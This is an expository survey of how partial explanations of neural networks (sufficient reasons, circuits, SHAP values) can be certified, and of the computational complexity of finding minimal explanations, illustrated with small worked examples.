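# Certifying partial explanations of neural network behaviour with provable bounds

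## Stating the claim to be certified

A partial explanation of a neural network is a subset of its input features or internal components proposed to account for part of its behaviour. For an image classifier, it might be the few dozen pixels that explain why the model classified a scanned digit as a 7. For a language model, it might be a small group of internal units that carry out one task. Engineers use such explanations to debug models, and auditors use them to look for bias. Most methods for producing them are heuristics. Researchers test the resulting explanations on a finite sample of inputs, so an explanation can hold for every input in the sample and still fail on another.

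A certificate is a checkable guarantee that a stated claim about an explanation holds under specified conditions. The word "certified" therefore means little without a stated claim. Papers in this field certify at least four different things under similar names. Many certificates also guarantee less than a reader might assume, because the best explanation (usually the smallest) is computationally hard to find.

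### Features and circuits

We treat a trained network as a fixed function $f$. It takes a list of numbers called input features, such as pixel brightnesses or the fields of a loan application. It passes them through layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the outputs of earlier layers. The last layer gives a class or a set of scores.

Explanations by input features start from one input $x$ and the network's prediction for it. A *sufficient reason* is a set $S$ of features that, held at their values in $x$, keeps the prediction fixed whatever the other features do. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition as

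$$\forall z:\quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x),$$

where $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. A *contrastive set* is a set of features whose change can alter the prediction, so that some $z$ exists with $f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x)$. The definitions are mirror images: a set fails to be a sufficient reason exactly when the features outside it form a contrastive set.

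*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a function small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if and only if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of $x_2, x_3, x_4$ equals 1. At the input $(0,0,0,0)$ the output is 0. If features 2, 3 and 4 are held at 0, the output stays 0 for either value of feature 1, so $\{2,3,4\}$ is a sufficient reason. Changing only feature 2 to 1 flips the output, so $\{2\}$ is a contrastive set, and so are $\{3\}$ and $\{4\}$. Every sufficient reason must therefore include features 2, 3 and 4, and none needs feature 1.

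Other partial explanations concern the inside of the network. Draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components (single neurons, for instance) and whose edges carry numbers from one component to the next. A *circuit* is a subgraph that someone claims produces a behaviour. Testing it means running it without the rest of the network, but the missing components have to hold some value, because the circuit may read from them. *Patching* is the replacement of their activations, the numbers they would normally output, with chosen values: zeros, averages over a dataset, or activations recorded on some other input. A circuit $C$ of the network $G$ is *faithful* if its outputs stay within a stated tolerance $\delta$ of the whole network's on a stated set of inputs,

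$$\| f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the set},$$

with $\alpha$ standing for the patched values. Change $\alpha$ and a faithful circuit may stop being faithful, so the patching scheme belongs in the claim.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a six-node network on two binary inputs. It uses exclusive or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they agree, so that anything combined with itself cancels to 0. The nodes are

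$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0,$$

and the output is $v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \dots \oplus v_6$. The copies of $x_1$ cancel, so do the copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the network computes $x_2$. Leaving a node out amounts to patching it with 0. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it gives exactly $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

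### Four claims that sound alike

The most basic claim is that an explanation is valid over a *domain*, the set of inputs (or of patched values) that the claim covers. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) let the domain be, for example, all inputs in which every feature is within $\epsilon$ of its value in $x$. They point out that the set of all features is always valid, since fixing every feature leaves nothing to vary. If $\epsilon$ is so small that the prediction never changes in the domain, the empty set is valid too. Similarly, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, note that the entire network is a sufficient circuit for itself. A proof of validity therefore doesn't show that an explanation leaves anything out. It also doesn't extend to a wider domain. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish *local*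 circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from *global* ones, which match it on every input. A local certificate is no evidence of a match on inputs outside its set.

A claim about size compares an explanation with the smallest valid one. It usually rests on a lower bound, a proof that no valid explanation has fewer than $k$ elements. Such a bound can hold even when the proposed explanation is invalid. In the six-node network, the empty circuit outputs 0, so every faithful circuit has at least one node. The circuit $\{v_2\}$ meets that bound but is not faithful, because it computes $x_1$.

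Scores are a different sort of object. Instead of selecting features, attribution methods give each feature a number, and the best-known such number is the SHAP value, a feature's average marginal contribution to the output over all sets of other features. With $n$ features it is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq [n]\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where $[n]$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others vary according to the data. The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms, which is why practitioners normally estimate it. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, instead compute a lower and an upper limit between which the exact value provably lies, and can narrow the gap as far as computing time allows.

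Even if the gap closes completely, the feature with the largest absolute score can be one that the sufficient reason leaves out. In the function of Marques-Silva and Huang, at $(0,0,0,0)$ and with all inputs equally likely, feature 1 has the exact value $11/64 \approx 0.172$ and features 2, 3 and 4 each have $-23/192 \approx -0.120$, but the sufficient reason omits only feature 1. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary variables. In 61.72 per cent of them, a feature belonging to no subset-minimal sufficient reason (one that is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed) outscores a feature belonging to one at some input.

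They conclude that SHAP values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, but that follows only if a feature's importance should be judged by whether it belongs to such a reason. Fixing $x_1 = 0$ raises the average output from $3/16$ to $3/8$, and the SHAP value correctly averages effects of this kind. Reading it as a measure of sufficiency is a mistake, and an exact certificate makes that mistake more likely.

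Finally, stability means that the tool that produced the explanation would have returned the same one from slightly different data. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) observe that swapping a few equivalent examples in the dataset that defines a concept can change the circuit a discovery method finds. They run the method on many random subsamples of the dataset and keep the components that it includes almost every time. They guarantee, at 99.9 per cent confidence, that up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset leave the decision on each certified component unchanged. In their default image experiments, $r$ is 1.

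A stable explanation need not be faithful. A tool that ignored its data and always returned $\{v_2\}$ would be perfectly stable. In a separate experiment, Anani and colleagues measure how well their certified circuits classify images when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the circuits of one network reach 95 per cent accuracy on their own classes, while the whole network reaches 78 per cent. They present this as a success, and for isolating a concept it may well be one. But the gap means that the circuits disagree with the network on at least 17 per cent of the images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the accuracies are 94 and 7 per cent, so the disagreement is at least 87 per cent. These circuits are not faithful in the sense defined above, even though their stability certificate is true.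 Anani and colleagues warn that readers could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

Validity does not guarantee stability either. The circuits $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$ both compute $x_2$ exactly and share no nodes. Two runs of the same search could return different circuits, each with a sound proof of faithfulness.

### Degrees of minimality

"Minimal" can refer to several properties of very different strength, and the six-node network is enough to distinguish them. Here they are from weakest to strongest.

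A valid explanation is *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one known element whose removal makes it invalid. Adolfi and colleagues introduced this notion because finding such an explanation takes little computation, but the explanation can still contain any number of unnecessary elements. An explanation is *locally minimal*, a term from Hadad and colleagues that is unrelated to local circuits, if it becomes invalid whichever single element is removed. It is *subset-minimal* if it becomes invalid whenever one or more elements are removed. A *smallest* explanation has the fewest elements of all valid ones. The papers call smallest explanations minimum or cardinally minimal, and often use "minimal" alone to mean subset-minimal.

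| Circuit | What remains after single removals | Strongest property it has |
|---|---|---|
| all six nodes | without $v_6$: $x_2$; without $v_1$: $0$ | quasi-minimal |
| $\{v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4,v_5\}$ | without $v_1$: $0$; without $v_2$ or $v_3$: $x_1 \oplus x_2$; without $v_4$ or $v_5$: $x_1$ | breaks at every single removal |
| $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ | without $v_1$: $0$; without $v_2$ or $v_3$: $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | breaks at every single removal |
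| $\{v_2,v_4\}$ | without $v_2$: $x_1 \oplus x_2$; without $v_4$: $x_1$ | subset-minimal |
| $\{v_1\}$ | without $v_1$: $0$ | smallest |

All five circuits compute $x_2$. Removing any single node from $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which still computes $x_2$, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. The circuit $\{v_2,v_4\}$ is subset-minimal, because removing either node breaks it and removing both gives 0, but it is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$.

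The table differs from Hadad and colleagues on one point. They present $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, with $v_1$ as its single essential node. It also meets a stronger condition under their own definitions, because removing any one of the five nodes changes the output, as the second row shows. One can still remove pairs, such as $v_2$ with $v_3$. The full network is a correct example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, since $v_6$ is always 0 and can be removed while $v_1$ cannot. The error does not affect their theorems.

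The number of subsets that qualify as minimal depends heavily on the notion of minimality. Of the 64 subsets of the six nodes, 16 compute $x_2$, and all 16 are quasi-minimal. The 8 that leave out $v_6$ stop computing $x_2$ if any single node is removed. Of the 16, 5 are subset-minimal, and only $\{v_1\}$ has the smallest size.

Checking single removals does not establish subset-minimality in this network because faithfulness is not monotone. A validity test is *monotone* if adding elements to a valid explanation always keeps it valid. Here $\{v_1\}$ is valid, $\{v_1,v_2\}$ is invalid because it computes $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is valid. The test for sufficient reasons is monotone, as Marques-Silva and Huang observe, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs on which the prediction could change.

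If the test is monotone, an explanation that breaks at every single removal is also subset-minimal. Suppose a smaller valid explanation sits inside it. Removing one element that the smaller explanation lacks leaves a set that still contains the smaller explanation. By monotonicity that set is valid, which contradicts the assumption that every single removal breaks the larger explanation. For an explanation with $n$ elements, it is therefore enough to check $n$ single removals instead of the removal of each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. This saving is why so much of the literature cares about monotonicity, though the resulting explanation is subset-minimal and not necessarily a smallest one.

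Relaxing "the prediction never changes" to "the prediction stays the same with probability at least 0.8" is a common way to get shorter explanations, but it can break monotonicity, because holding an additional feature fixed can turn a valid explanation into an invalid one. For the four-feature function at $(0,0,0,0)$, with all inputs equally likely, holding no features fixed keeps the output at 0 with probability $13/16$, which meets the threshold. Holding feature 1 at 0 lowers the probability to $5/8$, which does not. Bassan and colleagues say this lack of monotonicity is why even subset-minimal probabilistic explanations are hard to compute.

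### Sound and complete

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a domain. It may return a proof, a counterexample (an input in the domain that violates the property) or, in many tools, "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it proves only true claims, and *complete* if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

Definitions of soundness vary slightly between papers. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies soundness only to the answer "holds", so a sound but incomplete solver may report a violation that does not exist. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a reported violation as evidence that a feature is indispensable,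 because under the survey's definition soundness alone does not guarantee that the violation is real.

An incomplete verifier also affects the four claims unequally. Suppose a tool tests features one at a time and drops a feature only when the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change. If the verifier is sound, the final set is a sufficient reason. But whenever the verifier returns "unknown", the tool keeps a feature that may be unnecessary, so the final set may be far from subset-minimal and the tool cannot certify it as minimal.

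### Search, checking and the worst case

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of finding an answer, and of checking one, grows with the size of the input. Suppose a wedding host has sixty guests, three large tables and a list of pairs who cannot sit together. The host can check a finished seating plan quickly by going down the list and seeing whether any pair shares a table. Finding a plan can be much harder, because there are $3^{60}$ (about $4 \times 10^{28}$) ways to assign guests to tables and no known method is fast on every possible guest list.

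**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. **NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if the problem asks whether a seating plan that meets certain conditions exists, such a plan is the evidence. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

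**coNP** is the counterpart of NP, containing the problems for which evidence for a "no" answer can be checked quickly. For example, one working plan refutes the claim that no plan works, but confirming the claim may require ruling out every plan. Deciding whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is a problem of this kind, because a single counterexample shows that the answer is no.

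The **second level of the polynomial hierarchy** includes the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some condition holds?" For example, the host might ask whether the adults can be seated so that there is no quarrel wherever the children then sit. Here, we ask whether some set of $k$ features exists such that the prediction stays the same for every setting of the other features. Even if we guess the right set, checking it is a coNP question. The counterpart class $\Pi_2^p$ contains questions that start with "for every" instead.

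#P is the class of counting problems, such as counting the seating plans that work. Boetius and colleagues note that computing SHAP values exactly is #P-hard, so even a fast method for solving NP problems is not known to make it fast.

A problem is **fixed-parameter tractable** if the explosive growth in its running time depends only on some quantity that may be small in practice. If just eight of the sixty guests have any enemies, only those eight need careful placing, which leaves $3^8 = 6{,}561$ arrangements to try, and everyone else can sit anywhere. Adolfi and colleagues ask whether quantities such as a network's depth play the same role as the number of guests with enemies. If a problem is *W-hard* relative to a quantity, then by a widely held assumption, keeping that quantity small does not help in this way.

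All of these classes measure the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, then (unless P equals NP) no algorithm is both fast and correct on every network, but the problem may still be easy for a particular network. Boetius and colleagues make that point about SHAP values, which may sometimes be efficient to compute despite the theorem. Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easy, but they take the unfaithful circuits and task-dependent results of circuit-finding heuristics as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. Only an attempt on the network in question can settle which of them is right about it. A proof completed by a sound verifier is correct either way, because hardness only limits how often the verifier can complete one.

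## Checking whether the best explanation can be found

The simplest question about a partial explanation is whether a given candidate is valid. When the explanation is a sufficient reason, even this is hard to answer in the worst case. Finding the smallest valid candidate is harder still, and how much harder depends on the kind of model and on how many inputs the claim covers.

### From a formula to a network

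Checking a sufficient reason is a coNP question. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that it is also as hard as any problem in that class. They start from Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables using NOT, AND and OR, and convert them into networks. Each unit of the network outputs $\mathrm{relu}(t) = \max(0,t)$, where $t$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

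$$\text{NOT } x = \mathrm{relu}(1-x), \qquad x_1 \text{ AND} \dots \text{AND } x_m = \mathrm{relu}\bigl(x_1 + \dots + x_m - (m-1)\bigr),$$

and an OR is the NOT of an AND of NOTs. Extra units copy values forward so that each layer feeds only the next, and a last unit turns the result into a class, 0 or 1. The conversion takes polynomial time.

The formula ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR NOT $x_1$ OR NOT $x_2$ is true for all four settings of its variables, so the network built from it always outputs 1. The empty set of features is then a sufficient reason at $(0,0)$, or any other input, because no feature needs to stay fixed. If the last term, NOT $x_2$, is deleted, the formula becomes false at $(1,0)$. The network still outputs 1 at $(0,0)$, but the empty set no longer guarantees that output.

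We can build the network for any formula and run it on the all-zeros input. If the output is 0, the formula is not always true. If the output is 1, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the formula is always true. A fast test for sufficient reasons would therefore give us a fast way to check whether a formula is always true, and every problem in coNP can be translated into that check. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-*complete*, which means that it belongs to coNP and is as hard as any problem in coNP.

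Adding one neuron extends the construction to circuits. Let a network compute a formula $F$, add a neuron $N = \mathrm{relu}(1-F)$, and let the final output be 1 when $\tfrac12 - N$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The circuit that leaves out only $N$, with 0 patched in its place, always outputs 1, so it matches the network on every input exactly when $F$ is always true. Checking whether a given circuit matches the network on all inputs is therefore coNP-hard, even when the circuit leaves out only one neuron.

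### Choosing the set as well as checking it

Because the test for sufficient reasons is monotone, someone with a fast checker could reach a subset-minimal reason in $n$ checks. The smallest one is a different matter, because the question now has two quantifiers:

$$\exists S,\ |S| \le k,\quad \forall z:\quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

Barceló and colleagues prove it complete for $\Sigma_2^p$.

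The proof starts from a problem about formulas written as an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of literals (variables or their negations). The problem is to decide whether at most $k$ of the literals in the last term can guarantee that the whole formula is true. This can't be translated directly into finding a sufficient reason of size $k$ for a network that computes the formula, at an input that satisfies the last term, because the reason may use features from outside that term. For example, in (NOT $x_3$) OR ($x_1$ AND $x_2$), neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone guarantees that the formula is true, so the answer for $k=1$ is no. But at the input $(1,1,0)$, holding $x_3$ at 0 is enough to guarantee it, so the network has a one-feature sufficient reason.

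The repair is to make outside variables unaffordable. Write $k+1$ copies of the formula, give each copy its own version of every outside variable, and join the copies with AND. With $k=1$ the example becomes

$$(\lnot x_3 \lor x_1x_2) \land (\lnot x_3' \lor x_1x_2).$$

Holding $x_3$ at 0 now guarantees only the first half. In general, if only $k$ features are fixed, at least one of the $k+1$ copies has none of its private variables fixed, so that copy has to rely on the last term alone.

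This matters in practice for SAT solvers, which are programs that search for variable values that make a formula true. A solver can settle a coNP question in one run by searching for a counterexample, but no known polynomial-time translation lets it settle the smallest-reason question in one run. Checking every candidate separately is infeasible because a scanned digit with 784 pixels has about $10^{54}$ subsets of 30 pixels.

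Choosing and checking can be hard independently of each other, as the results of Barceló and colleagues for simpler models make clear.

| Question | Decision tree | Single linear unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ features flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
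| How many settings of the free features give output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a single linear unit, a greedy method finds the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output. It sorts the features by how strongly their present values support the output, then fixes them in that order, strongest first, until no values of the remaining features could change it. For a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a given set guarantees the output by following the branches still open and seeing whether they all end in the same class, but finding the smallest such set is hard. For a multilayer network, both checking a set and finding the smallest one are hard.

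### Usually instead of always

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, ask for a set of features that keeps the prediction fixed with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features take random values. For $\delta = 1$, this is the ordinary sufficient reason. When $\delta$ is at least one half but less than 1, the claim is weaker but the exact problem is harder.

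One counterexample refutes a claim that something always holds, but checking a claim that it holds 80 per cent of the time requires counting the cases where it does. The relevant complexity class is PP, whose typical problem is to decide whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true. Checking a single set of features is already PP-hard. Finding a set of at most $k$ features is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, the class of problems that would be in NP if a device could answer PP questions instantly. Wäldchen and colleagues describe that class as beyond the scope of conventional computing.

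The known hard problem is whether a solver can choose values for the first $k$ variables so that a majority of settings of the rest make the formula true. In an explanation, one can only choose which features to hold at their existing values. So in their proof, Wäldchen and colleagues duplicate each of the $k$ variables and pick an input where every original is 0 and every duplicate is 1. Holding the original amounts to choosing 0, and holding the duplicate amounts to choosing 1. An added term makes the output true in exactly half of the settings where an original and its duplicate disagree, so those settings cannot change the majority.

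The extra difficulty comes from probabilities very close to the threshold. For the four-feature function of Marques-Silva and Huang at $(0,0,0,0)$, the output stays the same with probability 0.8125 when no features are held fixed, and a modest random sample would show that this is above a threshold such as 0.7. With 200 binary features, the true probability can lie within $2^{-200}$ of the threshold, which is too close for any feasible sample to show which side it is on.

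Few users would care about a difference that small, so Wäldchen and colleagues allow a gap $\gamma$. The answer must be yes if some set of the required size reaches $\delta$, and no if every such set stays below $\delta-\gamma$. In between, either answer is acceptable. Sampling can then check a candidate set, which lowers the problem's complexity to $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{BPP}}$, where BPP contains the problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Choosing the features is still NP-hard, and so is approximating the smallest number needed reasonably well.

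### The same questions for circuits

Adolfi and colleagues apply this analysis to the internals of multilayer networks of the same kind, treating each neuron as a separate component. The table lists their results for local and global claims separately.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: do at most $u$ neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
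| Ablation: does removing some set of at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Clamping: does holding some set of at most $u$ neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Patching: can at most $k$ neurons, given their activations from input $y$, produce $y$'s output on other inputs? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
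| Necessary: do at most $k$ neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Robustness: does the output stay the same whichever $k$ or fewer neurons of a given set are removed? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in $\Pi_2^p$ |
| Counting: how many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The local versions of the first four questions are in NP because checking a proposed answer takes only a few runs of the network. Sufficient reasons differ because their definition already covers every setting of the free features. Adolfi and colleagues note that the local sufficient-circuit problem, being NP-complete, can be translated efficiently into a formula for a SAT solver. They prove that the global version is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, so no such efficient translation exists for it unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are equal.

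"Necessary circuit" can mean two things, and readers of a report need to know which one is meant. Adolfi and colleagues introduce it informally as the neurons that all circuits for a behaviour share, but their formal problem requires only a set that overlaps every sufficient circuit. The two definitions give different results on the six-node network of Hadad and colleagues, whose subset-minimal circuits are $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2,v_4\}$, $\{v_2,v_5\}$, $\{v_3,v_4\}$ and $\{v_3,v_5\}$. No node belongs to all five, so nothing is necessary in the informal sense. The set $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is necessary in the formal sense because it overlaps all five, and removing it leaves no way to compute $x_2$.

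A few questions are easy to answer. For example, one can find the neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every cat picture and no dog picture by running the network on both sets of pictures and checking each neuron.

### Why small circuits and shallow networks do not help

A reduction from a problem about friendships shows that the difficulty does not come only from very deep networks or very large circuits, so the hardness results matter more than they otherwise would.

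Suppose 100 people have 1,000 friendships among them, and we want to know whether some group of $k$ people are all friends with one another. We can build a network in which one input neuron feeds 100 person neurons, which feed 1,000 friendship neurons. Each friendship neuron is active only if both of its person neurons are. A group of $k$ people contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the output neuron gives 1 if at least that many friendship neurons are active. When the input is 1, the whole network outputs 1.

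For $k=4$, the question is whether a circuit of at most 12 neurons can produce the same output. Such a circuit needs the input and output neurons and at least 6 friendship neurons, which leaves room for at most 4 person neurons. Six friendships among four people means that all four are friends with one another, so the circuit exists exactly when there is a group of four mutual friends.

This network has one input and one output, and it has four layers whatever $k$ is. The circuit's size depends only on $k$. Trying every group works while $k$ is small, since there are about 3.9 million groups of four, but there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ groups of twenty. The problem is complete for the class W[1], and most researchers believe it is not fixed-parameter tractable relative to $k$.

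Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding sufficient circuits is W[1]-hard even when many quantities are limited at once, including the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the circuit's depth, width and size. Patching is W[2]-hard, one level higher in the W hierarchy, under similar limits. They also show that finding a small sufficient reason, the feature version of the problem, remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer.

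Robustness is an exception. If the set of neurons in question contains 15, one can remove each of its 32,768 subsets in turn and run the network each time. This answers the local question regardless of the size of the rest of the network. According to their table, the global question also requires a small number of input neurons, because every removal must be tested on every input.

Depth does make some difference on a finer scale. Barceló and colleagues compare networks by how hard it is to find the fewest features that must change to flip the output. Under an assumption about a hierarchy related to W[1], and with limits on the number of digits in each weight, they show that this is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, though it is intractable for both.

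### Networks a few neurons wide

Narrow layers might also make the problem easier. A network with only three or four neurons per layer passes only three or four numbers from each layer to the next, however deep it is. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a network, with a single input between 0 and 1, outputs 0 for any value of that input.

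At width 1, the question takes polynomial time to answer, because the network computes a function that only rises or only falls and has few straight pieces. At width 4, the question is NP-complete. At width 3, it is NP-complete if the input must come from a discrete set of codes. Its complexity is still unknown at width 2, with or without that restriction, and at width 3 for arbitrary inputs.

The hard part of the proof is fitting the values of a formula's many variables into one number. Bournez and colleagues write each variable as a digit in base 4, using 1 for true and 3 for false. These digits leave a gap between the two cases, where the function the network computes can rise continuously from 0 to 1. Ordinary binary digits would require it to jump from 0 to 1 exactly at one half, which a continuous function cannot do. The network also carries a second number as a flag. For each clause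 of the formula, it sets the flag to $\tfrac34$, extracts the digits one after another, and clears the flag if some digit satisfies the clause.

For the formula ($y_1$ OR NOT $y_2$) AND (NOT $y_1$ OR $y_2$), setting $y_1$ to true and $y_2$ to false gives the input $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac{7}{16}$. The first clause clears its flag but the second does not, and the output is $\tfrac34$. Setting both variables to true gives the input $\tfrac{5}{16}$ and the output 0.

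An arbitrary input may not be a valid code, so Bournez and colleagues add a small block of two neurons per layer and repeat it $n$ times for $n$ variables. The result is zero only for inputs very close to one of the $2^n$ valid codes. Carrying this result forward alongside the code and the flag requires the fourth neuron.

Bournez and colleagues also prove the matching coNP result for deciding whether the output meets a given condition for every input. A network with one input feature has only two candidate reasons, the empty set and the feature itself, so the search is trivial. Yet even at width 4, if the predicted class depends on whether the output reaches a threshold, it is still coNP-hard to decide whether the empty set is enough to guarantee the prediction. They conclude that restricting width cannot by itself make verification tractable.

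### Proving that a model uses more than it needs

The questions so far about features concern one prediction at a time. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks which inputs can be removed from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. Inputs that the system never uses are easy to remove, while removing an input that affects the internal calculation but never the decision requires a proof.

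Checking one such removal is coNP-complete, by a variant of the argument about formulas that are always true. The proof adds a switch to a formula $F$, so that the system accepts outright when the switch is off, and when it is on, accepts outright only if $F$ is true. The switch can be removed exactly when $F$ is always true.

Asking for the smallest set of inputs to keep adds a second quantifier when explaining a single prediction. Simas shows that it does not when preserving the function everywhere, provided every combination of input values can occur. For example, either feature of $x_1$ OR $x_2$ is enough to explain the output at $(1,1)$, so there is a choice of which to keep, but preserving the function everywhere requires both. In general, under this condition, the smallest set consists of exactly those inputs that can change the decision when varied alone, and deciding whether it is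 within a given size limit is coNP-complete.

When some input combinations are impossible, there can again be a choice of which inputs to keep. If two hazard sensors always agree, an explanation of the controller can keep either one. For such systems, when a program specifies which combinations can occur, the budget question is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Narrowing the domain can therefore make the smallest explanation smaller but harder to find.

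Simas also tests a real classifier, a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four brightness levels. On 510 distinct held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to preserve every prediction. But 15 are necessary to preserve every prediction on all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions. Some of the possible inputs look nothing like handwriting, so whether the 11-block answer is wrong depends on which inputs the classifier will receive.

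### Does hardness explain misleading circuits?

Researchers often find circuits that match a network on the test data but diverge from it elsewhere, which some call an *interpretability illusion*. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results partly explain this. Popular search methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table. They can instead find quasi-minimal, locally faithful circuits, which resemble the circuits researchers want but lack some of their properties.

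The first part of this is sound, but the illusion can arise even when the search is easy. In the six-node network, the circuit $\{v_2\}$ computes $x_1$, while the whole network computes $x_2$. These agree on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the circuit looks perfect if tested only on those inputs. Searching all 64 of the network's circuits is quick, but a search that used only those two inputs could still return $\{v_2\}$. The digit classifier is an example of realistic size. Simas computed both minima exactly, and they differ because the domains differ.

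Computational hardness better explains why the problem is difficult to fix. Someone who suspects that a circuit fails outside the test set has no general fast way to check it on every input or to find a small circuit that would pass.

The argument about minimality also has a gap. Adolfi and colleagues say that a method that removes one component at a time is unlikely to solve the minimal-circuit problem, which they have proved hard. But the version they proved hard limits the circuit's size. A method that removes components until it can remove no more has no such limit, and the table lists the complexity of the version without one as open for both local and global circuits. Such a method can stop at a circuit that is not subset-minimal, because faithfulness is not monotone, but this does not show that every fast method must do so.

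### What the results assume

The completeness theorems don't depend on any unproved assumption. Concluding from them that no fast algorithm exists usually requires P to differ from NP, which was still an open problem in late November 2026. If P equalled NP, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and most of the questions above would also be in P, though the counting problems might still be hard.

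Some conclusions need a stronger assumption than P $\neq$ NP. Global circuits are strictly harder to find than local ones only if NP differs from $\Sigma_2^p$. The results about shallow networks and small circuits assume that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable, written FPT $\neq$ W[1]. This assumption is stronger because if P equalled NP, every problem in W[1] would be fixed-parameter tractable.

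A more practical objection is that the proofs only show that hard networks exist. Those networks encode friendships or formulas, which nobody trains networks to do, and a trained network may be nothing like them. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work and call for parameters that better describe how hard particular models are in practice.

In reply, Adolfi and colleagues say that because so little is known about the structure of trained networks, it makes sense to ask first what can be solved without assuming any structure. That is a good reason to do the analysis. Their other claim, that experiments suggest worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world complexity, is much less convincing. The worst case is an upper bound on the difficulty of individual networks. The experiments they cite show existing heuristics failing, but a heuristic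 can fail on a problem that is trivial to solve completely, as the six-node network illustrates.

The difficulty of finding an explanation also depends on the model's structure. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, 2025) study models that combine several simpler ones by voting. With a small number of decision trees, several kinds of explanation take polynomial time to compute. Three trees with 100 leaves each, for example, require checking at most a million combinations of leaves. The problems they study are already intractable for two linear models. Making the component models tiny does not help if there are many of them. The audit of the digit classifier was feasible for a similar reason to the small sets of trees. Its tree has 121 leaves, so comparing at most 7,260 pairs of leaves covers all 4.3 billion inputs.

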